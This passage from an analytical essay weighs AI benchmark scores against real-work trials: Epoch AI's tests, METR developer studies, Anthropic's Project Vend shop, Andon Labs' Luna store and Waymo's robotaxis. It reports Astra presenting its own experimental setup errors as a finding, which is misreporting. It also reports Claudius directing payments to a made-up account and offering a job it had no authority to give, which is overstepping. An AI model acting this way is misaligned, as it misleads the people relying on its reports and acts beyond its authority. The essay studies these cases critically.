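| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 26.9% | 18.1% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (offline tasks) | 72.6% | 70.2% | 65.7% |

AutomationBench tests office routines. According to *ShellBench* (2026), it has 600 public workflows in 47 simulated business applications, and the agent has to take into account company rules and misleading records. Software checks whether everything is in the right state at the end. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model operates a computer, and its score includes credit for partly completed tasks.

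The 58.5-point gap between Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and its 41.4% on AutomationBench doesn't show how much worse it is at work than at games, because the two benchmarks measure different things. On ARC-AGI-3, a system loses points for using more moves than a typical successful player. On AutomationBench, the score depends on whether business records end up correct, so a percentage point on one benchmark has no fixed value on the other.

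The rules for partial credit can also change a score greatly without any change in ability. Suppose a system has a 91.5% chance of getting each step of a ten-step job right, independently of the other steps. It would score 91.5% on average if every correct step earned credit, but only about 41% (0.915¹⁰) if the whole job had to be perfect.

This problem affects even two scores on the same benchmark. OpenAI doesn't say how it calculated the 59.3% for Agents' Last Exam. It lists Claude Fable 5 at 48.7%, but the model's full-pass rate in the June paper is 22.0%. Partial credit alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because Fable 5's average score in the paper works out at about 40%. OpenAI may have used different tasks or settings, so it would be wrong to say that the best result rose from 24.0% in June to 59.3% in September.

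A fair comparison would measure how close Astra is to people on each test. ARC-AGI-3 has a human baseline, and Astra is at or above it on nearly every level. OpenAI's table has no human scores for the three work benchmarks. If professionals averaged 60% on Agents' Last Exam under the same rules, Astra would be about as good as they are, but if they averaged 95%, it would be far behind.

The order of the models is easier to interpret than the size of the gaps between them. Astra comes first, Opus 5 second and Sol third on all four tests. Astra would still be first on ARC-AGI-3 with the 62.7% it scored in the standard harness. If the tests were unrelated, the chance of all four giving the same order would be 1 in 216. This is some evidence that progress on the games goes along with progress on work.

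The support is weak, however, because OpenAI chose which results to publish, and three models are a small sample. Other tests in the same announcement rank the models differently. On Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, Opus 5 scored 63.6% and Astra 57.2%. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* likewise found that Astra set a record on Epoch AI's index of math benchmarks but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on its software index.

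The table shows why Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 shouldn't be taken to mean that it is close to AGI. Astra still lost many points on simulated office work. Its ARC-AGI-3 score leaves almost no room for improvement, so the games can no longer measure any remaining distance to AGI under the Charter's definition.

### Epoch AI's test on its own jobs

Epoch AI has a human standard that the other work tests lack, because it knows what it expects of its own employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published on November 17, reports on six models that tried real tasks from Epoch's own work. All six fell short of the standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

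Epoch AI had described its approach a month earlier in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). In the October round, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather background information and use tools, as its staff do. Epoch AI then graded the results against a list of requirements it would apply to a person's work.

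*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision, so the score doesn't mean that the models could do 65% of the tasks. The requirements they met may also have been the easy ones, so it doesn't mean that they saved 65% of the effort.

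The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that required judgment. Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. The report might have met most requirements, such as being clear and well organized, but it was useless because its conclusion came from a mistake in the setup. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, where a human designer made a simple one.

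Epoch AI's selection of tasks makes AI's performance look slightly worse than it was. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the task had stayed in, at least one job would have counted as a success. Filtering the questions for Humanity's Last Exam causes the same problem to a greater degree. Hong and colleagues are open about the removal, and one success would not have changed their main conclusion.

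The test is also better evidence about expert work than about AGI. Epoch AI is a small research organization, and its jobs aren't a random sample of what people do. The test requires the quality Epoch AI expects from its employees, which many capable adults would not meet on their first day. The result is good evidence against the claim that current models could replace these particular researchers and designers.

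### Would a top score mean that agents are ready for industry?

Sun and colleagues gave their benchmark an ambitious name, "Agents' Last Exam". They mean that an agent that passes has shown it is ready for sustained, valuable work in the profession tested. They write that saturating the benchmark would indicate that agents could do the underlying work at a level "sufficient for real industrial adoption".

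This claim is better supported than a similar claim about puzzle games would be. The tasks come from projects that professionals completed, and they use the same software those professionals use. An agent that plans how to cut a metal part has done something a factory needs, whereas finishing a maze game is useful only as a sign of some other ability. The makers also keep about 90% of the tasks private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers.

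The public results are still too weak to support the claim about particular professions. The 150 public tasks cover 55 fields, fewer than three tasks per field. Even if an agent passed three out of three randomly chosen tasks in a field, that would show only that it can probably do at least 37% of such tasks. The full collection is much better, with about 27 tasks per field, but many of these are variations on one project, and the metal-cutting project alone accounts for 18.

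Sun and colleagues drew up a list of 55 fields, excluding physical work, and collected tasks to fill it. They say their benchmark covers all 55, compared with 16 for GDPval and 14 for the Remote Labor Index. Full coverage was expected, since they built the benchmark from their own list.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks should concentrate on the fields where advanced AI will have the most impact, rather than cover work this broadly. Their own 206 tasks leave out industries such as government and real estate. This is sensible for tracking the commercial value of the newest models, but it would be a poor test for AGI, because a system could do very well in chip design and finance and still lack the breadth of an ordinary worker.

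The grading method poses a more serious problem for the claim about industry, because it determines which work gets into the benchmark. Sun and colleagues would reject a task to design a role-playing game with monsters, for example, because no program could check the result, but they would accept a task to reproduce an existing game, since a program can compare the copy with the original. People who hire a game designer usually want a new game. In many jobs, deciding what to make is a large part of the work, and a benchmark that requires a correct answer in advance will tend to leave that part out.

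The Remote Labor Index used human graders instead of software, although they are slower, because its researchers found that checklists could miss bad design. Software grades the same work the same way every time and is cheap to rerun, while a human judge can recognize a good result that nobody specified beforehand. A claim about whole industries needs both methods, since industries include work that software can grade and work that needs human judgment.

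Even when work has a correct answer, a company can't check it as easily as a benchmark can. The grading program for the X-ray task has the right answers in a hidden folder, but a hospital with nine new X-rays has no such answers, so someone has to find out whether the agent examined all the images or guessed. If checking takes nearly as long as reading the X-rays, the hospital gains little from an agent that is usually right.

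## What happens when AI systems do real jobs

Real workplaces have the colleagues, interruptions and corrections that simulated jobs mostly leave out, and mistakes there cost somebody money. But researchers can rarely have 20 people and 20 copies of an AI system do the same job on the same day, so they usually have to choose between a controlled experiment in which people use AI as a tool and a less controlled trial in which an AI system does the whole job alone.

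### Software developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a controlled experiment with 16 experienced developers working on 246 tasks from their own projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. If the developers had chosen, they would probably have used AI where they expected it to help most, making the comparison unfair.

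Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterward they believed it had saved 20%. A survey of them would have shown a speedup instead of a slowdown, so workers' own reports of the time AI saves them are weak evidence.

METR began a larger experiment that August with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first experiment needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits needed 4% less. Both confidence intervals extend to 9% more time, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

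METR (2026) thinks these estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of surveyed developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

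Such choices can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the developer holds back the tenth task, the experiment finds no effect. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. These results fit this explanation, though nobody can estimate the effect on the tasks that developers never submitted.

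METR has since tried a design in which participants can't choose their tasks. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had eight hours to speed up the same program, which gives an AI model some additional training. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so its result can't replace the 2025 figure. The pilot also covers only one task, whose result is easy to measure.

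These experiments all test a person and a tool together. A spreadsheet makes an accountant faster without having general intelligence. An expert may also lose time with a capable tool by using it badly. So neither a speed-up nor a slowdown shows whether AI could do a developer's job alone.

### Claude runs a shop

Anthropic gave its model Claude a small but complete job, running a shop in the company's San Francisco office. *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Anthropic told the model that it owned the business, should make a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The model could search the web, set prices, keep notes and exchange messages with its customers, who were Anthropic employees.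 Staff from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and secretly played the wholesalers.

The model, nicknamed Claudius, found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to order sensitive items, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also charged $3 for a soda that employees could get free from the refrigerator next door. It once claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer.

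For the first-day standard, Claudius's response to correction matters more than any of these mistakes. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, and one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. In the plumbing test, this would be like cutting two smooth pipes after the correction and then going back to rough ones. Memory may have been part of the problem, since the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once and it had to rely on its own notes.

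Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a more successful shop. Claudius, the agent running it, used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and had better tools. It could now always see what it had paid for each item, and Anthropic required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with losses became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic also added a second AI agent as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them.

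Anthropic considers the required procedures among the most effective changes. But it changed the models, tools and instructions during the same phase, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The job also became easier because customers had begun to tire of asking for discounts. Procedures were a fair aid, since human employees get checklists too. But Anthropic's staff were the ones who learned from the first phase and redesigned the job, so the better results show that the system could do a well-organized job but show little about whether it could learn from its own mistakes.

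The agents still had trouble with unfamiliar situations. They were ready to agree on a price for onions months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Few human shopkeepers would have known that either, but Claudius's response to a report of shoplifting is harder to excuse. It offered the person who reported it a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was well below California's minimum. During a vote on what to name the AI chief executive, Claudius became confused and announced that a member of staff had won the job itself.

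Newer agents may be harder to fool. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters bankrupted an AI-run vending machine by talking it into giving away its stock. In June 2026, about 25 journalists at Fortune tried similar tricks on another Andon Labs agent. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that described an order as officially approved.

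### A store with human employees

Andon Labs has also put an agent called Luna in charge of a store in San Francisco, with a three-year lease, $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It chose the stock, set the prices and hired staff, whom Andon Labs formally employs. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It warned the worker and arranged extra training, and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules. A co-founder of the lab said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

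The store had not made a profit by August 2026. This is weak evidence against Luna, because new shops often lose money and no human manager ran the same store for comparison. Luna's forgetting its own policy is better evidence, because it had written the policy itself and needed no knowledge of retail to apply it.

Early in the experiment, Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth. Good Morning America quotes another founder, Backlund, as saying of this period that Luna could do the individual tasks of running a store but might lack something "more strategic". If he is right, a benchmark that tests each of a manager's tasks separately could miss the reason the store was failing.

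### One researcher's own job

In February 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI tried to get AI agents to do three tasks from the researcher's own work, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. The researcher then forecast when an AI system would do each one well enough to use:

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a website that runs a complex economic model | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
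| Analyze survey data and write an article | Readable, but with too many errors to be worth fixing | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Main text copied to one site, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The researcher finds writing an article easier than building the website but expects AI to take longer to master writing. Two reasons are that AI companies can earn more from coding, and that good writing is hard to score, which makes it harder to train a model to write better.

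The third task is tedious and takes the researcher about two hours. One agent couldn't copy the whole text at once, so it began scrolling down the page and reading it screenshot by screenshot. Another got further, but its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the faulty version to more than 10,000 subscribers.

The researcher also tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 could learn from feedback, giving it about 40 comments over two rounds. The model added the missing graphs and links, but new problems appeared, and the researcher decided it would be easier to start again.

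This was an informal test. The researcher chose the tasks, knew that a machine had done them and was judging a possible replacement. More time spent on instructions might have produced better results. But the judgment carries some weight, because the researcher knew what usable work looked like and would have had to publish it.

AI could succeed at all three tasks without taking over the job. The researcher expects the work to shift toward whatever AI still does badly. If AI wrote better questions for Epoch AI's podcast, for example, its staff would still have to understand the answers and ask good follow-up questions during the interview.

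Epoch AI's larger tests in October and November 2026, which used work from across the organization, are the closest to a repeat of the three tasks. No model met the standard for an employee. This fits the low forecasts for the end of the year but doesn't show whether they were right, because the tests didn't simply repeat those tasks. The forecast for articles also allows two rounds of comments, so a first draft that needs revision could still succeed.

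### Driving as a whole occupation

Waymo's driverless taxis provide far more evidence than a shop or a researcher's desk. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, gives the company's figures for more than 270 million miles through June 2026. Waymo says its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The cars give more than half a million rides a week.

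On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" and barred it on November 11, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The company says nobody was hurt and no car crashed.

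The crash figures and the suspension are compatible. Construction closures make up a small part of all driving, so a system can be much safer than people on average and still handle closures badly. The average may also be weak evidence of how safe the system is on freeways. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that Waymo had used freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas, and that it began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025. Most of the 270 million miles were therefore probably driven on other roads.

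People drive into closed lanes too, and without knowing how often, we can't conclude from three cars that Waymo is worse. But similar incidents in May had already led to a pause and corrective changes, and the department says the cars kept entering active construction zones afterward. One clear warning would usually be enough for human drivers, while Waymo's engineers have to find a correction that works. Once they do, they can give it to every car in the fleet.

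People also still do part of the work. Remote staff can help a Waymo car that runs into trouble, and Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the system is "highly automated" but not autonomous. He warned that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so many of the recorded miles were driven by earlier versions.

Driving is still the strongest case here of a machine doing most of a common job, but it is only one job. A taxi driver who lost that job could soon start in a warehouse and learn the work from a supervisor, while Waymo's software would be useless there.

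Waymo's failures on the freeway may show where general ability helps within a narrow job. A person who has never seen a particular arrangement of cones and patrol cars can usually guess why someone put them there. Waymo's cars may lack this kind of understanding, but a fault in detecting the cones could have the same result. If engineers can fix the problem with more training on construction zones, the cars will become better drivers without becoming much more general.

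### Work that is easy to check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer a broader explanation of why AI systems can do so well on tests and still disappoint at work. They see "a growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but no simple check shows whether a research question was worth asking. In the first results from their project CRUX, which gives AI agents long, messy tasks, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading agents produced.

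If they are right, benchmarks that software can grade will tend to overstate how well AI does at work, because they test work that is easier for AI. The same problem affects a major study of AI's effect on AI research, for which METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up on more complicated work is uncertain. Outsiders also can't easily check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

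The gap doesn't explain every failure. Anyone can check whether an agent copied the right footnotes or whether a car stayed out of a closed lane. An agent failed at the footnotes in February 2026, and newer agents may manage them, but the freeway incidents are more recent, from that November. Some easily checked work is hard because it depends on handling unfamiliar screens or roads, and a benchmark made of neat text files would miss that difficulty too.

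### Why ability and adoption differ

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit AI's effects on society more than the technology's abilities will. They have a stake in this idea because they had just founded a research organization to study such limits, but it helps explain why slow adoption doesn't prove inability. Between November 10 and November 12, for example, a regulator stopped allowing Waymo's cars to drive on freeways in California, though the cars had not become worse at it.

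Cost and liability can have the same effect. Suppose a clerk costs $200 a day and makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 days, while an AI system costs $30 a day and makes one every 200 days. If each mistake costs the company $50,000, the clerk's expected cost is $250 a day and the system's is $280, so the company keeps the clerk. If a change in the law reduces the cost of a mistake to $20,000, the expected costs become $220 and $130, and the company switches to the system even though the system's abilities haven't changed.

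A tool can also make workers more productive without benefiting their organization as much. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the gains only partly carried over to the firms' software output or employment. With AI agents, human review delayed the work. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of the code changes needed revision.

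This delay is only partly organizational. A firm can hire more reviewers, but code that needs more revision also points to a weakness in the agents' work. Field data often mix organizational problems with weaknesses in the agents, so a fall in output or a delay in adoption doesn't show how much each contributed. To find out, an employer would have to examine the work itself, as Epoch AI did.

A machine can replace workers without being intelligent. Automatic elevators replaced nearly all elevator operators using buttons and a motor. If driverless taxis eventually replace most taxi drivers, many more jobs will disappear, but those losses won't show whether the software could learn any other job.
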